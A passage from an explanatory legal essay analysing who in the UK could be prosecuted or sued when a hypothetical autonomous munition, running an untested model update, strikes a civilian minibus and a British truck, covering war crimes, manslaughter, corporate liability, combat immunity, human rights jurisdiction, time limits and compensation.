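The major aimed at tanks, and so didn't intend to attack civilians in the everyday sense of the word. But section 66 of the 2001 Act has a wider definition of intent, copied from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under this definition, people also intend a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the Court's appeal judges, ruling on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, took "will occur" to mean that the consequence is virtually certain. British courts must take the Court's decisions into account.

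At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the model has an 84% chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle, which is a grave risk but some way short of certainty. At 6% the chance is 99.6%, which ought to be close enough to certainty if the major knew the rate. Even then, the major could argue that the operator would stop most wrong attacks. If the operator let through only 8.3% of them, as the West Point cadets did with wrong advice, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle at the 6% rate would fall to about 36%.

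Prosecutors would also have to persuade the court that a commander who foresees civilian deaths as a side effect has directed the attack *against* civilians, and many lawyers would dispute that.

The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage. This crime exists only in wars between states, so prosecutors could not charge it if the battlegroup was fighting an armed group. The Elements of Crimes, which British courts must consult, require the attacker to have personally judged the harm excessive. A major who never asked what the 2% referred to cannot have made that judgement, while one who did the arithmetic and launched anyway may have. The rule therefore creates a poor incentive, because a careless major is safer from this charge than an informed one.

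A conviction may be easier under the Geneva Conventions Act 1957, which punishes grave breaches, including wilfully making civilians the object of an attack in a war between states. The trial judges in the Galić case held that recklessness could count as wilful, and the strict definition of intent in section 66 of the International Criminal Court Act 2001 does not govern the 1957 Act. A major who understood the risk to the traffic and didn't care might therefore be guilty, though the defence could again argue that civilians were not the "object" of the attack. No British court appears to have decided a case under the 1957 Act about an attack of this kind.

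### A commander whose subordinate is a machine

Section 65 of the 2001 Act makes a military commander responsible for war crimes by forces under their effective command if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to submit the matter to the authorities. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so at first sight the section seems to cover a major who ought to have asked about the update.

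A case based on command responsibility fails because it requires an offence by someone else. A munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit an offence. If the operator honestly believed the label, the operator committed no war crime either. The major then has no subordinate's crime to be responsible for, regardless of what the major should have known.

The section would apply if the operator had knowingly let the munition hit the minibus, and the major had heard the same operator boast about doing the same thing a week earlier. Prosecutors have been cautious about charging commanders even when a subordinate was plainly guilty. In 2006 Corporal Donald Payne became the first British serviceman convicted of a war crime under the 2001 Act when he admitted the inhuman treatment of Iraqi detainees in Basra. One of the detainees, Baha Mousa, had died. Prosecutors charged Payne's commanding officer,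 Colonel Jorge Mendonça, only with negligently performing a duty, and the judge cleared him in 2007.

Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. English judges do not extend criminal statutes by analogy, so Parliament would have to change the law. The analogy is also imperfect, because a commander's duties include reporting the offender, and reporting a weapon to the service police would serve no purpose. Without a guilty subordinate, the offence would more honestly be described as failing to supervise a weapon carefully enough.

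### The officer who let the update through

The officer who accepted the untested model was probably not under fire and had nine days to think. If the officer knew that JSP 936 required a retest, and released the model without either a retest or a recorded reason for skipping it, a charge of negligently performing a duty would have a good chance of succeeding. The best defence would be that testing was somebody else's job, so the case could depend on whether the project had named a responsible person.

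Courts martial have convicted soldiers for bad planning. In May 2012 machine-gun fire from a live exercise at Castlemartin, in Wales, killed Ranger Michael Maguire, who was resting in an area that was supposed to be safe. Six years later a court martial convicted the captain running the exercise of gross negligence manslaughter, and two others responsible for planning it of negligently performing a duty.

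A 2017 Court of Appeal ruling would make a manslaughter charge over the update harder to prove. An optometrist, Honey Rose, failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly and so missed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The court quashed her manslaughter conviction, holding that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have found if she had done the examination.

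The officer could use the same argument, since without the retest nobody knew that the false-alarm rate had risen. But a weapon that picks its own targets is dangerous by design, whereas most eye tests reveal nothing dangerous, so a court could decide that releasing one with an unknown error rate carried an obvious risk of death whatever a retest would have shown. The officer could reply that a commander would still choose the area and an operator would still watch the alerts.

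Prosecutors would also have to prove that the update caused the deaths. Suppose it raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%. If the new model makes all the old one's mistakes and some extra ones, there is a one-in-three chance that the old model would have picked out the same minibus. The chance could be much lower if the new model no longer makes some of those mistakes. The probability that the update made the difference is therefore between 67% and nearly 100%. Because 67% is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt, the prosecution would need to run both versions on the video.

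Leaving the Army may protect an officer from prosecution. In April 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told MPs that prosecutors have only six months to charge someone with a service offence after that person stops being subject to service law (Hansard, *Armed Forces Bill (Fifth sitting)*, 2026). The bill has a clause on time limits for charging certain offences. A civilian court could still try the former officer for manslaughter, but not for negligently performing a military duty. If a civil servant in Britain had accepted the update instead, section 15 would not have applied.

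### The programmer

Almost none of these laws cover a programmer at the US firm. Section 68 of the 2001 Act allows the prosecution of an American who acted in America only if that person later comes to live in the UK. The Act treats people in the country on work or study visas as residents. An American who retrained the model in Texas and took a job in London two years later could in theory face a war crimes charge in the UK.

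In practice, prosecuting a programmer would require unusual facts, because programmers seldom intend anyone's death. A programmer who secretly trained the model to attack ambulances would be guilty as the main offender, with the battlegroup as an unwitting instrument. A war crime must also be associated with an armed conflict, so an engineer who finished a model in peacetime would have a better defence on this point than one who sent out an update nine days before a strike.

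Like command responsibility, aiding and abetting fails when there is no underlying crime. The helper must also intend to assist the crime and know the facts that make it criminal, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Supplying an army that might misuse a product is therefore not enough. But an engineer who learned from a customer's support requests that an allied unit was deliberately using the munitions to attack buses would risk prosecution by continuing to send that unit updates.

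Manslaughter is the only realistic charge for ordinary carelessness. Under an 1861 Act, English courts can try British subjects for manslaughter committed abroad, so a British engineer at the munition's maker could stand trial over deaths overseas. A delay between the mistake and the death is not in itself a defence. A gas fitter who botches a boiler in March can be guilty of manslaughter if it kills a tenant in November.

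The number of people between the engineer and the deaths is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. In English law, another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation, but a later careless act usually doesn't. If the maker had warned the Army in writing that nobody had tested the update on local vehicles, and the Army used it anyway, the engineer could argue that the Army made an informed choice. If the engineer had kept quiet about bad test results, the Army's choice would not have been informed, and its carelessness in accepting the update would probably not break the chain.

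### The director and the company

Directors are most at risk of prosecution when someone has warned them of a danger. In March 1993 four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Two instructors had already left the activity centre and written to its managing director, Peter Kite, about its poor safety. In 1994 a jury convicted both him and his company of manslaughter, the first such conviction of a company in English history. A director of the munition's maker who read an internal email about misidentified minibuses and shipped the update the same week would be in a similar position.

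Kite's company was small enough for his guilt to be treated as the company's. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*, a company could formerly be guilty only if someone representing its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. This rule protected large firms. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, 193 people died, but the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because the prosecution could not show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty.

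Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes from December 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the change to all offences and came into force on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A company now commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the test is the person's function, not their title. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation runs all or a substantial part of its activities, or who actually manages them. The maker's head of software would probably qualify, but the engineer who retrained the model would not. If engineers made all the mistakes, this rule would not make the company liable.

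Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation can be convicted over how its senior management organised the activities that caused a death, even if no individual is guilty. The Act applies to the Ministry of Defence, but section 4 exempts operations in which troops face attack or the threat of attack, preparation for and direct support of those operations, and hazardous training. The Ministry could argue that fielding the update was preparation for such an operation.

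The military exemption doesn't protect the firm that made the munition, but the firm can't be prosecuted under the Act for the five deaths because the victims were harmed abroad. The Act covers only deaths from harm suffered in the UK or in a few other places, such as British ships. If the same munition had veered off a range in Wales and hit a minibus there, the firm could have faced trial.

Section 250 of the 2026 Act may again allow companies to be convicted of gross negligence manslaughter, which the 2007 Act abolished as a corporate offence. If the maker's head of software were personally guilty of it over the deaths abroad, prosecutors might argue that the company is guilty too, since section 250 covers any offence. The company would reply that Parliament specifically abolished that liability and has not expressly restored it. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

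### After five years

Part 1 of the *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021* creates a presumption against prosecution once five years have passed since the alleged conduct. Prosecutors may then bring or continue a case only in exceptional circumstances. The Attorney General must also consent to new proceedings in the Court Martial or an English court. The presumption does not affect how prosecutors decide whether there is enough evidence.

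Prosecutors must give particular weight to two matters if they tend against prosecution. One is the effect of operational conditions on the person's judgement or mental health at the time. The other is the public interest in finality, where an earlier investigation has ended without charges and no compelling new evidence has appeared. Evidence is new if no earlier investigation took it into account. A copy of the old model that the US firm handed over in the seventh year would be new evidence, but prosecutors would still have to decide whether it was compelling. If one of the two survivors died of their injuries a year after the strike, the five years would still run from the day of the strike.

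The Act excludes some offences from the presumption. In January 2021, when it was still a bill, it excluded only certain sexual offences, according to the *Overseas Operations Bill Briefing* (2021) by REDRESS, a charity that represents torture survivors. The House of Lords then voted by 333 to 228 to exclude genocide, crimes against humanity, torture and war crimes as well, Forces News' *Overseas Operations Bill* reports. The Act as passed excludes all four, along with grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. It also excludes offences against fellow members of the forces, Crown servants and defence contractors. Parliament has since made only minor changes to Part 1, such as adding the Defence Serious Crime Command to the list of investigating authorities. The Armed Forces Bill had no clause on the presumption when it reached the Lords in June 2026.

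In the minibus case, these exclusions oddly mean that war crimes charges never expire, though they would probably fail for lack of intent. Manslaughter, the most serious charge that could plausibly fit, comes under the presumption. After five years the presumption would benefit the major and the operator, who were serving on an overseas operation at the time, but not the officer who accepted the update from a desk in Wiltshire, or any civilian. It doesn't appear to cover negligent performance of a duty, because the Act defines a relevant offence by reference to section 42 of the Armed Forces Act and to ordinary crimes.

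### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the possibility that everyone in a case like this might escape blame. He started from the idea that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and a user who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

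Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have tried to surrender. In Sparrow's view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine made its own choice, much as parents stop being responsible for their grown-up children. Blaming the commander would be unfair if the commander could not control the aircraft's choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that armies should therefore not use these weapons.

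Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a legal case for banning fully autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that a commander who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime would be guilty. In other cases, they argued, the operator would lack intent, and command responsibility would not apply because a robot is not a criminal subordinate. They also pointed to the obstacles to suing governments and manufacturers.

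These arguments apply only partly to the hypothetical munition, because it did not keep learning after launch. Nobody could have predicted that it would attack that particular minibus, but a simple test could have measured how often it attacked minibuses. The disagreement is largely about whether controlling the rate of mistakes is enough to make someone responsible for a particular mistake. For negligence it usually is. A brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand explodes, for example, can be negligent even if it doesn't know which bottle will.

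Human Rights Watch therefore had a strong case on war crimes, but it overstated the accountability gap for British soldiers. They can go to prison for careless work, and the officer who accepted the update might well do so.

### Whether existing law is enough

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that wars have always included accidental deaths for which nobody was criminally responsible. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because it found that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital.

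The comparison is fair for one strike, but much weaker for a weapon that an army uses many times. If the Army launched the munitions a hundred times in the same conditions, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 180 attacks on civilian vehicles, minus any that operators stopped. Calling all 180 accidents would be misleading, because the Army could have predicted the total to within a few dozen.

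Others reply that someone was at fault earlier, in design or approval. That is true of the minibus case, but courts do not add up several people's small failings to make one serious crime. If the engineer, the officer, the trainer and the major were each slightly careless, none of them was grossly negligent, even though their combined carelessness killed five people. Corporate manslaughter was meant to solve this by judging how a whole organisation ran its activities, but it cannot be used against the Ministry for deaths in a foreign war.

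*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training card made in collaboration with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, starts from the British government's view that existing law is enough. It then uses an analogy from the philosopher Deane Baker. If a dog attacks someone unexpectedly, its owner or handler is still accountable, and the trainer may have to answer questions too. If a neighbour lends out the dog and forgets to mention that it is aggressive towards postmen, the neighbour and the borrower share the blame.

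The analogy works well for accountability, and the neighbour's missing warning closely resembles the missing retest. But a dog owner is *criminally* liable mainly because Parliament created a specific offence. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can be guilty without being careless, and can be jailed for up to 14 years if the dog kills someone. There is no such offence for autonomous weapons. The government's view is also about the rules of war, which a state can break without any individual committing a crime.

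Offences of recklessness or negligence could fill much of the gap, as section 15 already does for people in uniform. But its maximum sentence of two years is low for five deaths, and it does not apply to the civil servants and engineers who make many of the important decisions. A new offence of recklessly releasing an untested targeting model could cover them.

An offence of reckless attack would be harder to write. Every commander who attacks near civilians knowingly takes some risk with their lives, so the court would again face the proportionality question of whether the risk was justified. Prosecutors might also find it easiest to charge the operator, whose inaction is recorded in the log, and not the people who set the 20 seconds.

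Parliament had an opportunity to consider such an offence in 2026, through the Armed Forces Bill. When the bill reached the Lords in June, it contained a clause on drones, but the clause was meant to let defence personnel interfere with drones belonging to other people.

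## When victims can sue the Ministry of Defence

Even if nobody goes to prison for the minibus strike, the victims can still sue for compensation. Proof is easier than in a criminal trial, because the claim only has to be more likely true than not. But the Ministry of Defence has several defences that don't depend on whether anyone was careless, and how well they work depends heavily on who is suing. Suppose one claimant is the widow of a man who died in the minibus, and the other is a corporal who was badly injured while driving a British supply truck, when a second munition from the same launch dived on it.

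### Suing the Crown

Under section 2 of the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*, the Crown is liable for civil wrongs as if it were "a private person of full age and capacity". It is liable for its servants' wrongs only if the claimant could have sued the servant personally. The widow therefore has to find a particular person who wronged her husband, such as the official who accepted the untested update, even though her claim is against the Ministry. The corporal can do the same, and he can also rely on the Crown's own duties as his employer, such as providing safe equipment and proper training.

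Until 1987, section 10 of the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* generally barred a soldier from claiming for an injury that another member of the forces caused on duty, if a minister certified that the injury would count towards a pension. The *Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987* lifted the bar for anything done after 15 May that year.

Section 2 of the 1987 Act lets the Secretary of State revive the bar by order, for all purposes or only for some, if this seems necessary or expedient because of a national emergency or warlike operations abroad. Lord Mance noted in his dissent in the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013) that no minister had yet used the power. An order would not affect claims over earlier conduct, including the corporal's claim, but a government could make one at the start of a long war to stop later casualties from suing.

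### Whose law applies

Under an Act of 1995, English judges deciding a claim over a death abroad normally apply the law of the country where the victim was when injured. The widow would therefore need an expert to explain what counts as negligence there. The judge can apply another country's law instead if it is "substantially more appropriate".

In December 2023 the Supreme Court applied English law to a claim by Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had held in secret prisons in six countries. He was suing the British Government over questions that its intelligence officers had allegedly supplied for his interrogations. English law applied because he had no say in where the CIA took him and much of the officers' alleged conduct took place in England. In the widow's case, a judge would probably apply the law of her husband's country because he was travelling on a road there, although she could point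 out that an official accepted the update in Wiltshire.

English law is more likely to govern the corporal's claim, because he and the Ministry are both British and he was there only because the Army sent him. The soldiers' negligence claims in *Smith* also proceeded under English law.

Which country's law applies can decide a case before the court considers fault. Hundreds of Iraqis sued the Ministry over detention and ill-treatment during the British presence in Iraq, and Iraqi law governed their claims for civil wrongs. English courts normally apply the time limit set by the law that governs the claim. Iraq's limit was three years from the day the claimant knew of the injury and who had caused it, and many had sued later than that.

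Iraqi law suspends the time limit for a claim while an obstacle makes it impossible to sue. In *Iraqi Civilians v Ministry of Defence* (2016), the claimants argued that an order of the occupying authorities was such an obstacle because it had prevented anyone from suing coalition forces in Iraqi courts. The Supreme Court disagreed because the order had never prevented them from suing in England. The widow could make the same mistake if a local lawyer told her, correctly, that the local courts could not hear her case.

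### Crown act of state

If foreign law governs the widow's claim, the Ministry can raise Crown act of state, the rule that English courts will not decide some claims over acts of government abroad. The leading judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Rahmatullah (No 2) v Ministry of Defence and another* (2017), which covered several detention cases. British forces captured Yunus Rahmatullah, a Pakistani, in Iraq in 2004 and handed him to the Americans, who held him in Afghanistan until 2014. British troops captured Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan, in 2010 during an operation against a Taliban commander and held him for more than three months. Rahmatullah sued under Iraqi law and Mohammed under Afghan law.

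The Court of Appeal had allowed the defence only where the Government could show compelling reasons of public policy. The Supreme Court instead made it depend on the kind of act involved. The act must be inherently governmental. The Crown must have done it abroad, in its dealings with other states or their subjects, and must have authorised it beforehand or approved it afterwards. Lady Hale added that the act must be so closely connected to foreign policy that it is necessary in pursuing that policy, and described the acts that qualify as "a very narrow class of acts". Detaining suspected insurgents as part of a military campaign could qualify, but the Government accepted that torture and the mistreatment of prisoners could not.

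Lady Hale assumed that the rule can also cover killing. She thought it would make no sense to protect soldiers who kill an enemy but not soldiers who capture one. The Ministry would therefore argue that launching the munitions at enemy armour is the kind of act the rule protects.

The widow could reply that the policy was to destroy enemy vehicles and that killing the passengers of a minibus did nothing to further that policy. Lord Mance described the people British forces had detained as "reasonably suspected to be insurgents". Nobody suspected her husband of anything, so the Ministry would have to persuade a judge that the label an untested model put on his vehicle is as good as a soldier's reasonable suspicion.

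The Ministry could not easily solve this by approving the strike afterwards. Later approval protected a naval officer in *Buron v Denman* (1848). He had freed slaves in West Africa and burned the compounds that held them, and a Spanish slave trader sued him for the loss of property, including the slaves. The claim failed because the Government had endorsed the officer's actions. But a minister who endorsed the destruction of a minibus would contradict the Ministry's account of the strike as a mistake. Lady Hale also warned that the rule does not give the authorities "carte blanche" to ratify wrongs of any kind.

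The widow might have a stronger claim over the update than over the launch, because the rule covers acts done outside the United Kingdom and the official accepted the update in Wiltshire. The Ministry would argue that the update hurt nobody until the battlegroup used it in a military operation abroad. No court appears to have decided how the rule applies to a mistake made in Britain that killed someone overseas.

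The UK Supreme Court left open whether the rule can defeat a claim by a British citizen, so a British passenger might be in a better position than a foreign passenger in the same vehicle. Nobody disputed that the rule is no defence to a claim under the Human Rights Act.

### Combat immunity and the Challenger tanks

Combat immunity, the bar on negligence claims over acts in battle, is the main obstacle for the corporal. It goes back to a 1940 collision off Australia between a warship and a merchant ship. The Australian government argued that its navy owed no duty of care during operations against the enemy. Australia's High Court accepted this principle and said it applied even when no enemy was in sight, but a warship on its way to an anchorage would still have to take care. The government eventually had to pay because the captain had navigated badly.

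The immunity can also defeat claims by civilians, though English judges interpret it narrowly. In *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), British soldiers on peacekeeping duty in Kosovo shot two civilians dead, and the judge held that the soldiers owed the victims a duty of care.

It is unclear whether the Ministry could use combat immunity against the widow if foreign law governed her claim. In the *Smith* case, Lord Hope said the immunity removes the question of negligence from the court's jurisdiction, which would bar her claim too. Lord Mance thought it was a conclusion that the English law of negligence imposes no duty in battle. On his view, it should not affect a claim under another country's law.

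The *Smith* case arose partly from an event on 25 March 2003, the fourth day of the British offensive against Basra. Just after midnight a Challenger 2 tank crossed to the enemy side of a canal. Its commander, Lieutenant Pinkstone, saw hot spots through his thermal sight and thought they might be men moving in and out of a bunker. He described their location wrongly to a sergeant, who could not find the hot spots himself but gave permission to fire after Pinkstone reported four more.

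The hot spots were men on top of another British Challenger. Pinkstone did not know its battlegroup was there. He had also lost his bearings and thought he was firing in a different direction. His first shell fell short and blew the men off the tank. The second went inside, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and seriously injuring Trooper Andrew Julien.

Allbutt's widow sued the Ministry, along with two injured soldiers, Julien and Daniel Twiddy. They complained that the tanks had gone to war without devices that automatically identify a vehicle as friend or foe, and without equipment that shows a crew where it is and which way it is looking. They also said soldiers had received too little training in recognising vehicles. They did not accuse Pinkstone of anything, because he had fired in combat.

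The court heard two other families' claims at the same time. Roadside bombs had killed Private Phillip Hewett in 2005 and Private Lee Ellis in 2006 while they were driving lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers around Al Amarah. Ellis's vehicle lacked a new part for its bomb-jamming equipment, and the Army fitted that part to the camp's other Snatches within days of his death.

The Ministry asked the judges to reject the negligence claims without a trial, arguing that combat immunity covers everything that leads to death or injury in combat, however long before the battle it happened. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the immunity that far and let the Challenger claims go to trial. Lord Hope, for the majority, reasoned that people who train soldiers or fit equipment to tanks have "time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". He also doubted an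 earlier ruling that had extended the immunity to planning the operation in which the injury occurred, because some of that planning might take place far from the fighting. The court also let the Ellis negligence claim go to trial, because local commanders might have made some of the decisions during active operations.

The ruling did not find the Ministry negligent. Lord Hope warned judges not to impose "unrealistic or excessively burdensome" duties, and thought claims over high-level decisions about policy or resources would be hard to win. In a House of Lords debate that November, Lord Hope (2013) stressed that combat immunity "remains part of our law".

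The three dissenting judges thought such a trial could not avoid examining decisions made in battle. According to the Challenger claimants' own pleadings, an officer on the firing side had been told where the other tanks were and had not passed this on. The Ministry could argue that this was the real cause, and the judge would then have to consider it. Lord Mance also feared endless judgments in hindsight, asking whether the British defeat at Isandlwana in 1879 should count as a failure to supply signalling equipment, a failure to form a defensive camp or a shortage of screwdrivers to open the ammunition boxes.

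Hindsight is a danger, but courts deal with it whenever someone sues a surgeon, by asking what a careful person would have done with what they knew at the time. The Ministry settled the Snatch claims in 2017, and the Defence Secretary, Sir Michael Fallon, apologised to the families for delays in bringing in better-protected vehicles. Because of the settlement, the majority's approach has had little testing at trial.

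### Whether autonomy weakens the immunity

Pinkstone misidentified the other Challenger himself. In the minibus case the model made the identification, not a soldier, and the people who trained, tested and accepted that model were far from the fighting. If machines take over more of a soldier's decisions, the decisive mistakes will probably move from the battlefield, where combat immunity is strong, to offices and test ranges, where it is weak.

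| Decision | When and where | Would combat immunity stop a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not abort | During the attack | Yes |
| The major approves the area | Shortly before, near the fighting | Probably |
| An official accepts the untested update | Nine days before, in Wiltshire | Probably not |
| A project team decides that 20 seconds is enough | Months or years before, in Britain | No |
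| Ministers choose to buy a cheaper munition with a poorer camera | Years before, in London | No, but a judge would probably treat the choice as political |

The claims would depend on when and where the careless decision was made, and the widow and the corporal would be complaining about officials' decisions. The Ministry could point out that the munition went wrong in combat, but Pinkstone's shell also did its damage in combat.

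Lord Mance raises a better objection. The Ministry could blame the major for sending 12 munitions over a busy road, because it probably cannot be sued for that decision. The Army would have a financial reason to blame the soldier nearest the fighting. Blaming the soldier shouldn't always work, because a later careless act seldom breaks the chain of causation.

Software also makes it harder to separate procurement from battle. The official in the minibus case had nine days, but an engineer might send out a new model overnight because enemy jamming was bringing down every munition the battlegroup launched. A judge could reasonably treat that as part of active operations, even if the engineer was in Wiltshire. This creates a bad incentive, because the Army would be better protected from lawsuits if it updated its weapons at the last minute.

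Lord Carnwath, another of the dissenters, thought claimants were "caught on the horns of a dilemma". The closer a decision is to the battle, the more likely combat immunity is to cover it, but the further away it is, the more it looks like a choice about policy and money that judges should leave to ministers. His argument applies well to the camera, because a better one might have meant buying fewer munitions, but not to the missing retest, which would have cost little and which the Ministry's own policy required.

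*Smith* also poses a difficulty for the widow because it was about what the Ministry owes its own soldiers. No court appears to have decided whether officials who test weapons owe a duty of care to foreign civilians. *Bici* helps her, but the soldiers in that case could see the people they shot. If English law applied, she could also rely on a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that police officers owed a duty of care to an elderly woman they knocked over while arresting a drug dealer. That ruling weakens the dissent in *Smith*, which relied on the protection judges had given the police in older cases. The older cases were mostly about police failing to stop a criminal, whereas the Army's own munition killed the widow's husband.

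The corporal's claim might succeed even on Lord Mance's view. He accepted that the Ministry could be liable for an accident caused by defective equipment if it could just as well have happened on Salisbury Plain, the Army's main training area in England. A model that misidentifies a supply truck as a tank would presumably make the same error there.

In English law, the corporal could also rely on a 1969 Act that binds the Crown. If a defect in an employer's equipment injures an employee and a third party is at fault for the defect, the Act treats the employer as negligent too. He could therefore win by proving that the US firm trained the model carelessly, without proving that any official was careless. He would, however, have to persuade the judge that a poorly trained model is a defect in equipment.

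Both claimants must prove that the update made a difference. For the minibus, the probability of at least 67% would be enough in a civil claim, though it falls short in a manslaughter trial. Both claimants would also have to show that a retest would probably have led the Army to hold the update back.

### When human rights law reaches abroad

The Human Rights Act lets people sue British public authorities for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. A claimant must show that the victim was within the United Kingdom's "jurisdiction", which in the Convention roughly means its authority or control.

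The corporal meets the jurisdiction requirement because all seven judges in the *Smith* case agreed that British soldiers remain within British jurisdiction wherever they serve. But the majority held that judges must not use the right to life to impose unrealistic demands on military operations, so his negligence claim is probably stronger than his right-to-life claim.

The law on claims like the widow's has changed several times. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim over NATO's 1999 bombing of a Belgrade television station, because being able to bomb people did not bring them within a state's jurisdiction. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the court held that Iraqis whom British soldiers had killed in Basra in 2003 were within British jurisdiction, because the UK was then helping to govern that part of Iraq. The widow could rely on *Al-Skeini* if the battlegroup were occupying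 the area and running its security, but probably not if it were fighting beside an ally whose own government was still in charge.

*Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021) concerned the five-day war of August 2008. By 11 votes to 6, the court held that the shelling and bombing during the fighting fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. It reasoned that when armies are fighting for control of an area in a "context of chaos", neither side controls the area or the people in it. But it held that Russia had a duty to investigate the deaths. The ruling leaves civilians with the least protection from the Convention during the most dangerous days of a war.

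The court took a different view in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia* on 9 July 2025. It ruled that Russia had exercised authority and control over people affected by its attacks across Ukraine, even in places it did not hold, until it ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022. The judges saw those attacks as different from the confused fighting of 2008 because they were planned over a long period and on a vast scale.

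The same judgment dealt with Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it still found that Russia had breached the right to life because nobody had taken proper steps to verify the target. This would be a very useful precedent for the widow if she could establish jurisdiction, but jurisdiction over MH17 rested on Russia's control of that part of eastern Ukraine.

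The Ministry would argue that the 2025 ruling was a response to an exceptional invasion and that a British battlegroup defending an ally is closer to the Georgian case. The widow could answer that the strike that killed her husband was not chaotic, because a major had marked out 12 square kilometres and set a 30-minute limit, and a computer had recorded each attack. The army would find it awkward to claim such precise control over its weapons and then tell a court that it controlled nothing. Her argument is good, but the European court has not held that careful planning of a single strike is enough for the Convention to apply. British judges are reluctant to extend the Convention's reach further than that court clearly has, so she would probably lose in England and have to go to Strasbourg.

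### The time limits for a strike on 1 March 2027

Part 2 of the Overseas Operations Act 2021 restricts late claims against the Ministry. Judges could previously allow a late personal injury or human rights claim, however old, if they thought that fair. For overseas operations, they can now do so only until six years after the event or 12 months after the claimant's date of knowledge, whichever is later. They must also consider how well service witnesses are likely to remember events and how a late trial would affect their mental health. These limits apply to claims by soldiers as well as foreign civilians.

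If the munitions struck on 1 March 2027, the dates would be as follows.

| Claim | Normal deadline | Last day on which a judge could allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act | 29 February 2028 | 28 February 2033 |
| Negligence under English law | 1 March 2030 | 28 February 2033 |
| Negligence under a foreign law with a three-year limit | About 1 March 2030 | Whatever that law allows, up to 28 February 2033 |

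These dates assume that the claimant knew the essential facts immediately, as the corporal would but the widow might not. Her date of knowledge is the day she first knew, or ought to have known, both what had happened and that the Ministry was responsible. If she first learned on 1 June 2034 that the munition was British, and could not reasonably have found out sooner, she would have until 31 May 2035 to bring a late human rights claim. The Ministry might argue that she ought to have known years earlier from a newspaper report. A family that suspects a British strike should therefore see a lawyer before the Ministry confirms anything.

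### What the money amounts to

The widow's damages would be hard to predict. If foreign law governed her claim, it would determine which losses count, such as grief or lost earnings, but an English judge would calculate the sum by English methods. If English law governed, she could claim the financial support her husband would have given her and a fixed sum for bereavement, which the Government set at £15,120 in 2020.

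The best-known awards to Iraqis, made in *Alseran v Ministry of Defence* (2017), are lower than many people would expect. Mr Justice Leggatt awarded £33,300, £28,040, £12,700 and £10,600 to four men whom British forces had detained in Iraq in 2003 and 2007. The largest award, to Abd Al-Waheed, consisted of £15,000 for a beating after his arrest, £15,000 for other inhuman treatment, including sleep deprivation, and £3,300 for 33 days of unlawful detention. The judge allowed the human rights claims although the men had sued years late. The 2021 Act would now usually prevent a court from allowing such late claims. None of the four had died, so the case is only a rough guide to what the widow might receive.

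Most claims end without a judgment. In the financial year 2020–21, the Ministry settled 417 Iraqi claims, many over ill-treatment or unlawful detention. In a settlement, the claimant agrees to drop the lawsuit and the Ministry usually admits no liability.

The Ministry can make a voluntary (*ex gratia*) payment without a lawsuit and without accepting liability. Because the payment is voluntary, a family that receives nothing or too little generally has no right to more. In Afghanistan, British claims officers heard complaints locally and considered local custom when deciding what to offer. Action on Armed Violence calculated from the Ministry's records that the Ministry paid £688,000 for 289 civilian deaths between 2006 and 2013, an average of about £2,380 each.

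Such payments can reach a family within weeks, when it may need money for a funeral or a new home, and nobody has to prove negligence. But the Ministry decides claims against itself, and a family should also check whether accepting payment means giving up the right to sue. A British battlegroup could not simply start making these payments today, because the system used in Afghanistan has lapsed.

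If the ally belongs to NATO, a 1951 treaty provides another route to compensation in peacetime. When British troops on exercise in Estonia damage a farm, the Estonian authorities handle the farmer's claim, and the UK normally reimburses 75% of the cost. But the arrangement excludes war damage in hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, so it would probably not help the widow.

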